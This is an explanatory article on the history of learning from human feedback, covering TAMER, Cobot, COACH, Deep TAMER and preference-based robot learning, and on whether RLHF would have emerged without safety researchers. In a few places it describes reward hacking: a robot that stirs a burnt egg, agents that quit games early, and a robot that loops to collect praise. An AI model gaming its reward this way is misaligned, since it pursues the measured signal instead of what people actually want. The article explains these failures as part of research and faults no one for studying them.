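# Learning from human feedback before 2017, and whether RLHF would have reached products without safety research

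## What RLHF is, and what it means to ask whether it would have come anyway

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems to behave in ways people prefer. People compare samples of a system's behaviour and say which they prefer, and a separate model learns to predict those preferences. Developers then train the system to produce behaviour that the model predicts people will prefer. They use RLHF mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots, and most people first encountered its results in ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents RLHF as the core from which the wider set of techniques now known as post-training grew.

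Robotics and interactive-learning researchers developed the main parts of RLHF before 2017 without any thought of AI risk. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind then made it work on larger systems, mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Whether others would later have done the same work without them matters to anyone who wants to credit them for useful chatbots or blame them for the commercial race that followed.

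### Why rewards are hard to write

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At each step the system observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy, and the record of what it observed and did over a stretch of time is a trajectory. In the standard formal version, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) set out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

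R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. For a language model, the policy is the rule it uses to pick its next words, and a trajectory is a whole answer.

A designer usually writes the reward by hand, which works for a video game with a score but works badly for household chores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear which function of camera pixels and joint angles would be high when the eggs are good. A designer can write a roughly right reward, such as one for keeping the egg moving in the pan, but the robot may then keep stirring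 after the egg has burnt. This is usually called reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues collect other examples, including agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

Yet nearly anyone can look at two plates of scrambled egg and choose one. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes tasks of this kind as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Much of what people want from a chatbot is like this too. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert puts two short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side and asks which is better. Readers can answer that, though none of them could write down a formula for what makes one poem better.

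### Demonstrations, evaluative feedback and comparisons

A person who cannot write a reward can still show the system what to do. The system can copy the demonstrations directly. For language models this is called supervised fine-tuning, which is further training to imitate chosen example answers, without reinforcement learning. The system can also infer a reward that would explain the demonstrations, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Both methods need someone who can perform the task, and Christiano and colleagues point out that people cannot easily demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own. Kaufmann and colleagues add that systems that learn from demonstrations struggle to outperform their teachers, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine, just as a fast driver may well prefer a cautious chauffeur.

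Evaluative feedback requires less of the person, who only signals how good or bad the system's latest behaviour was, by pressing a button, giving a thumbs-up or marking it out of five. But a mark on its own has no fixed reference point. A trainer may praise a clumsy step in the first hour and scold the same step in the tenth, because they are judging it against what the system can usually do by then. When a mark covers a long stretch of behaviour, the system also has to infer which action earned it, but marking every action soon becomes tedious for the trainer.

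In a comparison, a person judges which of two behaviours or answers is better. Kaufmann and colleagues report that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings and suffer less from bias and inconsistency. But they provide less information, at most one bit per choice between two options, and a model trained on so little information can easily learn to favour an incidental feature of the preferred clips instead of what people liked about them. The two options must also be roughly comparable, which is a problem if one robot started next to the table and the other in the hall.

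Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces numerical rewards with comparisons or rankings, and researchers disagree about where it ends and RLHF begins. Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the broader category, covering almost any method in which human feedback defines the goal. By that definition RLHF is old, which nearly settles whether it would have existed without safety researchers. A narrower definition fits modern practice better and allows a fairer test of that question. Under this definition, RLHF trains a reward model to predict how people would judge a behaviour, then uses that model to train a policy.

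### The loop

In this narrower sense RLHF has three steps:

1. Collect judgements. The system acts, and people compare samples of what it did.
2. Fit a reward model. Training adjusts the model until its scores predict the choices people made.
3. Train the policy. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm runs as usual, with the reward model's scores in place of a hand-written reward.

The improved policy then produces new behaviour, people judge some of it, and the cycle repeats.

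RLHF uses a reward model because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to judge themselves. Instead, people judge a small sample and the model scores the rest. Developers can also test the reward model on its own before they train anything against it. The steps of RLHF are useful for comparing older systems with modern ones. A system in which the trainer's signal changes the policy directly has no reward model. A program that learns to score options and then picks the best one available has a kind of reward model but no reinforcement learning.

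Repeating the loop also matters. As the policy changes, it produces behaviour that nobody has judged, where the reward model may be badly wrong, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding behaviour that the reward model scores too highly. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new judgements during training kept the policy from exploiting such errors.

Lambert counts the steps differently for language models. He puts supervised fine-tuning first, so that the model can answer questions, then the reward model and reinforcement learning. The difference is mostly in how the steps are counted, but it matters for the argument over credit. A chatbot made this way is trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so its success does not by itself show which was responsible.

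### Turning comparisons into scores

People supply choices, while reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons. Let R(A) and R(B) be the summed rewards that the reward model assigns to two clips, A and B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

Suppose the summed rewards are 2 for A and 1 for B. Exp 2 is about 7.39 and exp 1 is about 2.72, so the model predicts that the person picks A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, as Lambert notes, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, which estimate the chance that one player beats another from the difference in their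 ratings.

Fitting the reward model reverses the calculation, starting from the recorded choices and finding the scores that make them most probable. Training does this by minimising a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person in the example picks A, the penalty is about 0.31 and the scores move a little. If the person picks B, the penalty is about 1.31, and the correction, which narrows the gap between the scores, is nearly three times as strong. After enough comparisons, the scores produce a ranking that matches most of the recorded choices.

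No set of scores can reproduce the preferences of someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) object more generally, in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, that the theory of reinforcement learning assumes a stable reward, while human preferences drift over time. A reward model is therefore a stand-in for what people want that is useful only up to a point, and a policy trained against it for too long can keep changing without really improving.

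### Four questions in one

"Would RLHF have come anyway?" runs together at least four questions:

1. Would the method have existed?
2. Would someone have scaled it up to large neural networks?
3. Would it have reached products, and when?
4. Would a substitute have served as well?

These tests apply to every case, from TAMER, an early method of training agents by approval and disapproval, through the 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, to ChatGPT and its rivals. Together, the answers describe the method's counterfactual availability, meaning whether, when and in what form it would have existed if a given group had not worked on it. An outcome is overdetermined if more than one of the causes present was sufficient to produce it. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a 2024 post by the LessWrong user johnswentworth, argues that a discovery probably had little counterfactual impact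 if someone else would have made it shortly afterwards.

The best evidence on whether the method would have existed without safety research is earlier work. If researchers with no interest in AI risk had already published a component, safety-motivated work did not cause it. Where the record has gaps, general studies of independent discovery offer a rough guide. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several and finds that in some academic fields about 2 to 3% of projects have a rival who makes the same discovery at about the same time. If that is the yearly chance that someone else publishes the idea, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54 to 67%. Rediscovery is more likely for important problems, because they attract more researchers. In structural biology, the most popular cluster of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median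 one. At a yearly chance of 10%, the probability of twenty years without a rediscovery falls to 12%. The 10% is Clancy's illustration, not a measurement, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, argue that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. They took 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced an earlier work in later citations. If several papers displaced the same work, they counted those papers as multiple discoveries. This is weak evidence that any particular technique was inevitable. The count depends on a "disruption index" of citation patterns, which *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects as invalid, and two papers can displace the same work without containing the same idea. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that funding and infrastructure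 shape how and when breakthroughs happen.

A method can exist and go unused, so we need to ask separately whether anyone would have scaled RLHF up. Scientists neglected Mendel's laws of heredity for decades before several rediscovered them. For RLHF, we need to know whether groups without a safety motive had the computing power, the skills and some reason to try the method on harder problems. Clancy argues that the fragile ideas are those that turn out to be important but did not look it beforehand, since few people work on them. The answer therefore depends heavily on how promising learning from human judgements looked to an ordinary machine learning researcher at the time.

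Whether RLHF would have reached products anyway is partly a question of timing. If it would have arrived two years later without safety researchers, they contributed two years of RLHF and whatever those years set in motion. Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2017 experiment, wrote in the discussion under his post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the thing to estimate is how much investment moved forward, and by how long. Groups that developed RLHF independently would be the natural evidence, but they are hard to find because the people most able to rediscover a published result read about it and stop looking. A laboratory that didn't invent RLHF after 2017 might therefore have done so if the 2017 paper hadn't existed, and one that adopted it might never have thought of it alone. One of Christiano's critics in the same discussion asked for examples of RLHF teams at organisations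 his involvement had not influenced, which is a demanding standard but the right one.

The evidence on substitutes comes from products built another way, mainly chatbots that relied on supervised fine-tuning. A fair comparison would hold the underlying language model fixed, since a stronger model can make up for a worse training method. It would also include more than average scores on standard tests, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about what hostile users can make it say. Christiano thought the most likely scenario without RLHF was that cruder alternatives would have worked just as well. If he was right, safety researchers could have been essential to RLHF and still have made little difference to when people got a usable chatbot.

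## TAMER and the training of agents by approval and disapproval

Much of the early work that resembles RLHF borrowed from animal training. Dog trainers often use a clicker, a small device whose sound the dog has learned to associate with a treat. A European patent, *autonomous robot* (2006), adapts the technique to animal-like robots. The trainer splits a behaviour such as digging into easier responses, clicks as the robot gets closer to the goal, and gives the main reward once it digs. The inventors intended the robots as pets, and their American patent, *Training of autonomous robots*, suggests that owners will enjoy a robot more if they can "tame" it. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) points out that two such projects, one with a robot dog and one with a simulated dog, never measured performance against an explicit standard. It was also unclear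 whether the method would work on harder tasks.

### Human signals used directly as reward

A more general approach is to run ordinary reinforcement learning and let people supply the reward. Researchers at AT&T Labs tried this in May 2000 with Cobot, a program in LambdaMOO. LambdaMOO was an online community where people chatted and acted out scenes by typing commands. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, which included raising a topic, introducing two users to each other and staying silent. Users could type a command to reward or punish it. Hugging Cobot also counted as a reward and spanking it as a punishment, but both had less weight than the direct commands.

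*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) reports that Cobot received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users over five months. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. This worked for the few users who gave a lot of feedback. One, "User M", gave feedback 594 times and clearly liked "roll calls", a word game in which users announce that they agree with a statement. Cobot's policy for User M came to choose roll calls 99% of the time. But 218 users gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and for most users the policy stayed close to random.

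The average reward fell over the five months, even from User M, whose tastes Cobot had clearly learned. Isbell and colleagues suggest that people got bored with things they had once liked, and that satisfied users saw no need to keep saying so. Either way, the reward that reinforcement learning tries to maximise no longer measured whether people were pleased. Cobot is the closest thing in this line of work to a chatbot that learns from its users. It came 22 years before ChatGPT, though it picked from a short menu of routines and did not learn to write.

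Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal ran a more controlled study at MIT, in which players had to teach a character called Sophie to bake a cake in a simulated kitchen. Players moved a slider to send her a reward between −1 and 1. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, all but one of the 18 participants succeeded, but they departed from reinforcement learning theory by giving more praise than criticism and by using reward to encourage actions Sophie had not yet taken. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, recount that when Sophie faced an empty bowl or tray on a shelf, 15 of the 18 players rewarded the object although she had never touched it. A standard algorithm would credit that reward to her most recent action.

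Generous praise can create another problem, which MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) describe in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* as "positive reward cycles". A system that maximises total praise finds a loop that keeps earning it. For instance, a robot praised for each step towards a door could collect more praise by repeatedly stepping back and approaching again than by going through.

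### How TAMER works

Peter Stone, one of Cobot's developers, later moved to the University of Texas at Austin, where he and Brad Knox took a different approach. They called it TAMER, for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. An agent here is any system that observes its situation and acts. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, removed the hand-written reward from the problem and treated the trainer's signal as something to predict. The agent repeats three steps:

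1. It acts, and the trainer, watching on a screen, may press a key for approval or disapproval. The program turns the keypress into a number, h.
2. The program compares h with the approval its model had predicted, and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
3. The agent predicts the approval for each action now open to it and takes the action with the highest prediction.

The second step is supervised learning, which means fitting a model to examples with known answers. In the 2009 experiments the model was a weighted sum of features f(s, a), numbers describing the situation s and the action a:

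Ĥ(s, a) = w · f(s, a)

After each signal, the weights w move a little in the direction that would have given a better prediction:

w ← w + α (h − Ĥ(s, a)) f(s, a)

The step size α sets how far the weights move. If the trainer presses nothing, the weights don't change, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied. The agent behaves as the trainer wants if the model ranks the available actions in the same order as the trainer would, even if the sizes of its predictions are wrong.

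The third step ignores the future entirely, so TAMER sets the discount factor γ in reinforcement learning's return formula to zero. Knox and Stone say that their algorithm "should not be seen as a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm" in the textbook sense.

Ignoring the future would be a bad idea with an ordinary reward. In checkers, the reward may be zero until the last move, so the algorithm has to work out which earlier moves deserve credit. But a person who knows the game can scold the agent for a move that loses no pieces now but will lose the game later. Knox and colleagues therefore conjectured that a trainer's signal reflects beliefs about an action's long-term effects. If so, the trainer has already looked ahead. Knox and Stone add that feeding such a signal to a reinforcement learning algorithm would add unnecessary computation, since the signal already determines what to do in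 each situation.

The conjecture depends on the trainer's foresight, because someone who cannot see where a move leads cannot give the agent useful feedback on it. Knox and Stone acknowledged in 2009 that TAMER might need changes for tasks where the trainer cannot see part of the behaviour or where its results are delayed.

Knox and colleagues also expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved. A model of the trainer would then have to track changing standards, so they recommended learning methods that give recent signals more weight. They had not yet tested this expectation about trainers, which later turned out to matter a good deal.

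### Correcting for slow reactions

People take time to react. In Tetris, the agent made less than one move per second, so a trainer could judge each move before the next. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb out, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, so it had taken several more actions by the time the trainer pressed a key to judge one.

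TAMER spreads the signal over recent steps according to how likely each was to be the one the trainer meant. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Each step's credit is the share of that 0.4-second window that falls within it. If the signal arrives just as a step ends, the four latest steps work out as follows:

| Step | Seconds before the signal | Overlap with the window | Credit |
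|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 | none | 0 |
| Second latest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The program uses these credits to average the features of the four steps, and updates the model as if the trainer had judged the average. If the model predicted approval of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for the four steps, from latest to earliest, the weighted prediction is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0.2, or 0.175. If the trainer's signal is +1, the error is 0.825, and the correction falls mostly on the two earliest steps. The latest step gets no credit because the trainer could not have reacted to it yet.

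### What the 2008 and 2009 experiments found

Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained Mountain Car agents. They used two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval, and were told nothing about how the agents learned. Four of the Tetris trainers and four of the Mountain Car trainers had no background in computer science. Knox and Stone set the Tetris results beside those published for agents that learned from the game's score:

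| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The last two methods search directly for good policies by trying out many of them. They learned nothing in the first hundred games or more, then ended up thousands of times better than TAMER. They are the obvious choice for producing a strong Tetris player, because a computer can easily play thousands of games. TAMER has the advantage in tasks where making thousands of attempts is impractical, such as driving a real car.

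Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suspected the learning method was responsible, so the result does not show that human judgement limits an agent to about 66 lines. Some of the much stronger players had used the same kind of model, a weighted sum of board features. Such a model may be able to describe excellent play but not predict a trainer's approval accurately, as TAMER requires.

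The Mountain Car results were less dramatic. Knox and Stone compared TAMER with two versions of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned to do well over three attempts and the other over 20. TAMER agents beat the three-attempt version throughout. They beat the 20-attempt version for the first five attempts and then roughly matched it. The five best trainers' agents beat both versions, while the five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt version. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better, though four people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

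Both tasks had a score, which Knox and Stone hid from the agents and used to measure the agents' performance. This made the comparison possible, but it meant the experiments did not test the case that matters most for RLHF, where nobody can specify a score.

### Adding reinforcement learning

TAMER agents learned quickly and then levelled off, while reinforcement learning agents started slowly but often performed better in the end. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to combine the fast start with the better final performance. They described human feedback as rich in information but flawed, because people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. A coded reward carries little information at any one moment but is correct by definition.

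They took two finished models of trainers' approval from the Mountain Car study, one typical and one the best of the 19, and tested eight ways of using them to help Sarsa over 500 attempts. The best method changed only how the agent picked its actions, by adding the predicted approval to Sarsa's estimate of each action's value. The weight on the predicted approval shrank by 2% after every attempt, so about 13% of it remained after 100 attempts and almost none after 500. With the typical trainer's model, several methods beat both Sarsa alone and TAMER alone in total reward and final performance. Most of the gains depended on starting Sarsa with pessimistic estimates, and the published figures use the best setting tried for each method.

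Another of the eight methods, more important for the history of RLHF, added the predicted approval to the coded reward and ran reinforcement learning on the sum. The method did well, so in 2010 a reinforcement learning algorithm was already training on the output of a learned model of human judgement. However, Knox and Stone gradually reduced the model's weight so that the coded reward took over, whereas in RLHF the reward model defines the task until training ends.

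One method used predicted approval to score situations instead of actions, and it barely changed the results. Knox and Stone inferred that trainers' signals mostly carry information about which action is better in a given situation, and little about which situations are better to be in. Reinforcement learning requires both, which suggests why dropping the coded reward would have been difficult. Knox and Stone allowed that trainers might have adapted to TAMER, which did not use information about which situations are better.

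In 2013 Knox and Stone used a planning algorithm to maximise the reward learned from human feedback over the long run. MacGlashan and colleagues describe two drawbacks, which are that the planner needed a model of how the environment responds to each action and that the way tasks ended needed special treatment. Still, apart from using ratings instead of comparisons, the method is close to RLHF, and it came four years before the experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind.

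### Feedback without a reward model

Other researchers used the human signal without modeling the trainer. *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, 2011) describes a controller for artificial arms that respond to electrical activity in the wearer's muscles. The controller used an actor-critic method, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates future reward. With only occasional signals from a person, it learned to control a simulated arm. Pilarski and colleagues meant the method for patients and clinical staff, who know when an arm moves correctly but have no reason to know how to program one.

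MacGlashan and colleagues tested the idea that trainers change their standards. They asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (generous reward). The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two rounds, some participants saw a dog that behaved badly, some a middling one and some a good one. In the third round, all of them saw the same middling behaviour.

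Participants gave the same first step of the third round an average of +9.8 if they had seen the bad dog, −18.3 if they had seen the middling dog, and −10.8 if they had seen the good dog. They were judging the step against what they had come to expect. TAMER treats each signal as a measure of the action itself, so the feedback its model had to predict changed whenever the agent improved.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that a quantity called the advantage describes this kind of feedback better:

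A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the return it can expect if it follows that policy from s onward. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the agent nearly always takes the worst one, V is about 0, so the middle action has an advantage (Q − V) of about +5 and deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always takes the best one, V is about 10, and the middle action's advantage is about −5. The best action's advantage falls to about zero as it becomes routine. This fits the way Cobot's satisfied users went quiet, although they may simply have got tired.

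Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the trainer's signal as an estimate of the advantage and changes the policy directly, so that approval makes recent actions more likely and disapproval makes them less likely. One of its developers used it to train a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, each in under two minutes.

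The same trainer also tried TAMER on the robot. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but tended to lose old ones while learning new ones, and it failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. In one constructed case, the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward near a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for that, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so it lowered the predicted approval for staying below that for moving.

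The comparison is suggestive at best, because the only trainer had helped design COACH and knew how to get the most out of it. But the fault in the constructed case is real, and it can affect any method that takes the size of a rating literally. Asking which of two actions is better avoids the fault, because an answer such as "staying is better than driving forward" has no size to misread. COACH also departs from RLHF by having no reward model, so the policy learns nothing while the trainer is silent.

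### Deep TAMER

Until 2017 TAMER worked only with fairly simple descriptions of a task, such as the 22 numbers that summarised a Tetris board. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network that could learn from the screen. They chose the Atari game Bowling because the best reinforcement learning systems of the time played it badly, with some scoring between 35 and 70 out of 270 after days of training.

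Two changes made the larger model practical. Before anyone gave feedback, Warnell and colleagues trained part of the network to compress two successive screens from 51,200 numbers to 100, which left the rest of the network much less to learn from people. The program also stored every signal and learned from it repeatedly, whereas the original TAMER used each one once. A 15-minute session produced about a thousand signals.

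Nine people each practised for ten minutes and then trained an agent for fifteen. On average, the agents beat their trainers' scores after seven minutes, and by the end they had outscored a professional game tester. Six of the nine agents finished with higher scores than their trainers. Agents trained with the original TAMER learned nothing useful from the screen, and neither did two standard deep reinforcement learning systems given the same fifteen minutes. Warnell and colleagues tested only one game, so it's hard to say how well the method would have worked on others.

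Many of their trainers also waited to see how many pins fell before pressing a key, two to four seconds after the throw. They were judging the outcome, whereas TAMER was built on the idea that trainers would predict it. Warnell and colleagues handled this by spreading credit over nearly four seconds, which worked better than the shorter delays that Knox and colleagues had suggested. This is manageable when the result arrives within seconds, but if it took an hour, a longer window would spread the credit over thousands of actions.

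Deep TAMER is useful but imperfect evidence on whether anyone else would have scaled up learning from human judgements. It came from a line of research that began in 2008, and it combined deep networks with a learned model of human feedback. But Warnell and colleagues already knew of the OpenAI and DeepMind experiment, and they presented their own method as less demanding. They noted that the experiment needed a simulator and about ten million steps, while Deep TAMER ran in real time on a consumer laptop. Keeping these requirements low was a sensible aim for robotics, but it gave them little reason to try far more computing power. Work on COACH took a similar direction, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended it to learning from raw images in the game Minecraft.

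### Why they did it, and who paid

These researchers gave practical reasons for their work. They wanted agents to learn from fewer attempts and to be teachable by people who cannot program. "Not everyone is an expert", Knox and colleagues wrote, but "everyone's a critic." The dangers described in the TAMER papers are those of a car that learns to drive by crashing or an investment program that learns by spending its firm's capital.

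One of their arguments resembles the case that safety researchers later made for RLHF. In 2008 Knox and Stone wrote that a reward can be hard to define when a task has several goals at once, such as driving fast while staying on the road and avoiding obstacles. They added that the right behaviour for agents that serve people sometimes depends on what a particular person prefers. So the difficulty of writing rewards was reason enough to study human feedback, even for people who were not thinking about advanced AI.

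TAMER's funding came from the usual sources for American computer science. The National Science Foundation and DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported the first papers. By 2010 the funders of Stone's group also included the Office of Naval Research and the Federal Highway Administration. *Deep TAMER* had four authors, three of whom worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. By then Stone's group also had support from Intel, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin.

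### What separated TAMER from RLHF

Knox later described his work as pioneering RLHF, and TAMER has two of RLHF's three steps. It collects human judgements and fits a reward model to them, and the agent can keep using the model after the trainer leaves. In the third step, RLHF trains a policy by reinforcement learning, whereas a TAMER agent takes whichever action has the highest predicted approval.

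That rule would seriously limit a language model, whose actions are single words or parts of words. A TAMER trainer would have to approve or disapprove of each word as it appeared, guessing what sort of answer it would lead to. In RLHF, a person judges the finished answer, and reinforcement learning determines which word choices made it good.

TAMER's trainers rated one action at a time, on a scale that shifted as the agent improved, whereas in modern RLHF people mostly choose the better of two behaviours. Other robotics researchers were already training agents from rankings before 2017, for their own reasons.

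Finally, TAMER needed a trainer who watched the agent live, and each trainer taught one agent. That suits a household robot, whose owner is there anyway and may want it to behave differently from the neighbour's, but not a product for millions of people. In RLHF, judges look at recorded samples whenever they have time, and a developer can train one reward model on the choices of many judges.

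## Robots that learned from rankings: preference-based policy learning

A swarm of small robots is hard to program because its owner cares about what the whole swarm does, while each program controls a single robot. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag addressed this problem by letting an expert rank what the robots did. They worked near Paris, partly funded by a European swarm-robotics project called Symbrion.

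Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, explain why the usual methods fail for swarm robots. Nobody knows how to write a reward for one robot when the goal is set for the whole swarm. Nobody can demonstrate the behaviour, because a person can hardly take a swarm robot's place and wouldn't know what to do there. Training in simulation is also difficult, because the computation needed to simulate a swarm grows faster than the number of robots. Small, cheap robots also differ from one another because of loose manufacturing, so a simulation predicts the real ones badly. An expert can still watch the robots and tell a better performance from a worse one.

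### The four-step loop

The method repeats four steps:

1. Demonstrate. The robot runs a candidate policy while the expert watches.
2. Rank. The expert places the policy among those the robot has already shown.
3. Learn a return estimate. The program fits a formula that scores the policies in the expert's order.
4. Generate new policies. The robot tries out variations on its own, scores them with the formula and picks one to demonstrate next.

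The loop starts from two policies. Random policies are usually too uninteresting to rank, so the program generates a batch of them and picks the one that puts the robot in the widest variety of situations, then the one that differs most from the first.

A policy in these experiments was a small neural network that turned the readings of eight infrared sensors into commands for two motors. To predict the expert's ranking, Akrour and colleagues described each policy by what happened when the robot ran it rather than by the network's weights, because a slight change in the weights can make a robot turn left at an obstacle instead of right, which changes everything that follows.

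At every time step the program records the sensor readings and motor commands. If the record differs from all earlier ones by more than a set amount, the program adds it to a list of "sensorimotor states". Otherwise the program counts it as another visit to a state already on the list. A policy's description is the share of time the robot spent in each state, so a robot that spent 70% of a run in the first state and 30% in the second has the description (0.7, 0.3). The robot can compute this without a map or any information about what the states mean. But the description omits the order of events, so a robot that visits the right places in the wrong order gets the same description as one that visits them in the right order.

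### From a ranking to a score

The return estimate is a weighted sum. If μ is the list of time shares and w is a list of weights, one for each state, the score of a policy is

J(μ) = w · μ

To find the weights, Akrour and colleagues used a technique that other researchers had developed for ranking search results. The program solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢⱼ

subject to w · μᵢ − w · μⱼ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0, for every pair in which the expert prefers policy i to policy j.

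The constraint requires the preferred policy to score at least 1 more than the other. The slack ξᵢⱼ allows a particular pair to fall short of that margin, with a penalty set by C. This helps when no set of weights can satisfy the whole ranking. The first term selects the smallest weights among those that fit.

Take two policies and three states. Policy A has time shares (0.7, 0.3, 0), policy B has (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the expert prefers B. The difference B − A is (−0.5, 0, 0.5). Ignoring slack, the smallest weights that separate the two scores by 1 are (−1, 0, 1), since (−1)(−0.5) + (1)(0.5) = 1. The program can now score a policy that the expert has never seen:

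| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| New policy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

After one comparison, the program has learned to seek out state 3 and avoid state 1. The expert may have preferred B for some other reason, in which case only further rankings can correct the mistake.

The score is an average over time, so it amounts to giving the robot a reward of +1 for each moment in state 3 and -1 for each moment in state 1. The return estimate is therefore a reward model in the sense used for RLHF. It differs from the Bradley-Terry model mainly in how it treats pairs that are already in the right order. Bradley-Terry training keeps pushing their scores slightly further apart, whereas this method stops once the gap reaches 1.

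States that no demonstration has visited get a weight of zero. If the goal were a fourth state, a policy that went straight there and stayed would score 0, lower than B's score. The program therefore adds a bonus for visiting a different set of states from any policy it has already shown. The bonus counts for more after a demonstration that improved on the last one and for less after a failure.

### A maze and a pair of robots

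Akrour and colleagues wanted a method that did not need a simulator, but they ran all of their 2011 experiments in one so that others could reproduce them. They also simulated the expert. In the first robot experiment, the robot had to cross a maze, which was difficult because its sensors reached only 6 centimetres, so every spot far from a wall looked the same. The simulated expert preferred whichever policy got closer to the goal or reached it sooner, and declared a tie if the difference was small.

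On average across 41 runs, the robot reached the goal after demonstrating 39 policies. It needed 140 without the learned estimate, when the expert had to judge every variation. Learning the estimate from the network's weights instead of the time shares worked no better than having no estimate.

In the second experiment, two robots had to explore an arena together while following the same policy. The simulated expert counted the floor tiles that either robot explored while they were near each other. Here the learned estimate cut the number of demonstrations to about a tenth.

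The robot needed less input from the expert but more trials of its own, a trade-off that RLHF also makes. In the maze, it tried ten rounds of seven variations between one demonstration and the next, or about 70 runs of up to 2,000 steps each. The simulated expert was also more convenient than a real one because it followed a fixed formula. As in the TAMER experiments, a usable score existed, but the experimenters hid it from the learner.

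### Choosing what to show next

An expert's patience is limited, so the next improvement was to choose demonstrations more carefully. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) asked the expert only whether each new demonstration was better than the best one so far. The program then calculated which demonstration would be most useful to show next.

After a few rankings, many sets of weights still fit everything the expert has said. Suppose that three sets remain, all equally likely, and that the best demonstration so far scores 0.3 under each. A cautious candidate scores 0.4 under all three. A risky one scores 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5, which averages only 0.23. But the robot can always return to its previous best if the expert dislikes the risky candidate, so what matters under each set of weights is the higher of the two scores. These are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.3, for an average of 0.53, and the robot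 should demonstrate the risky candidate. The general formula, for a candidate u and a previous best u*, is

EUS(u) = average over plausible w of max(w · u, w · u*)

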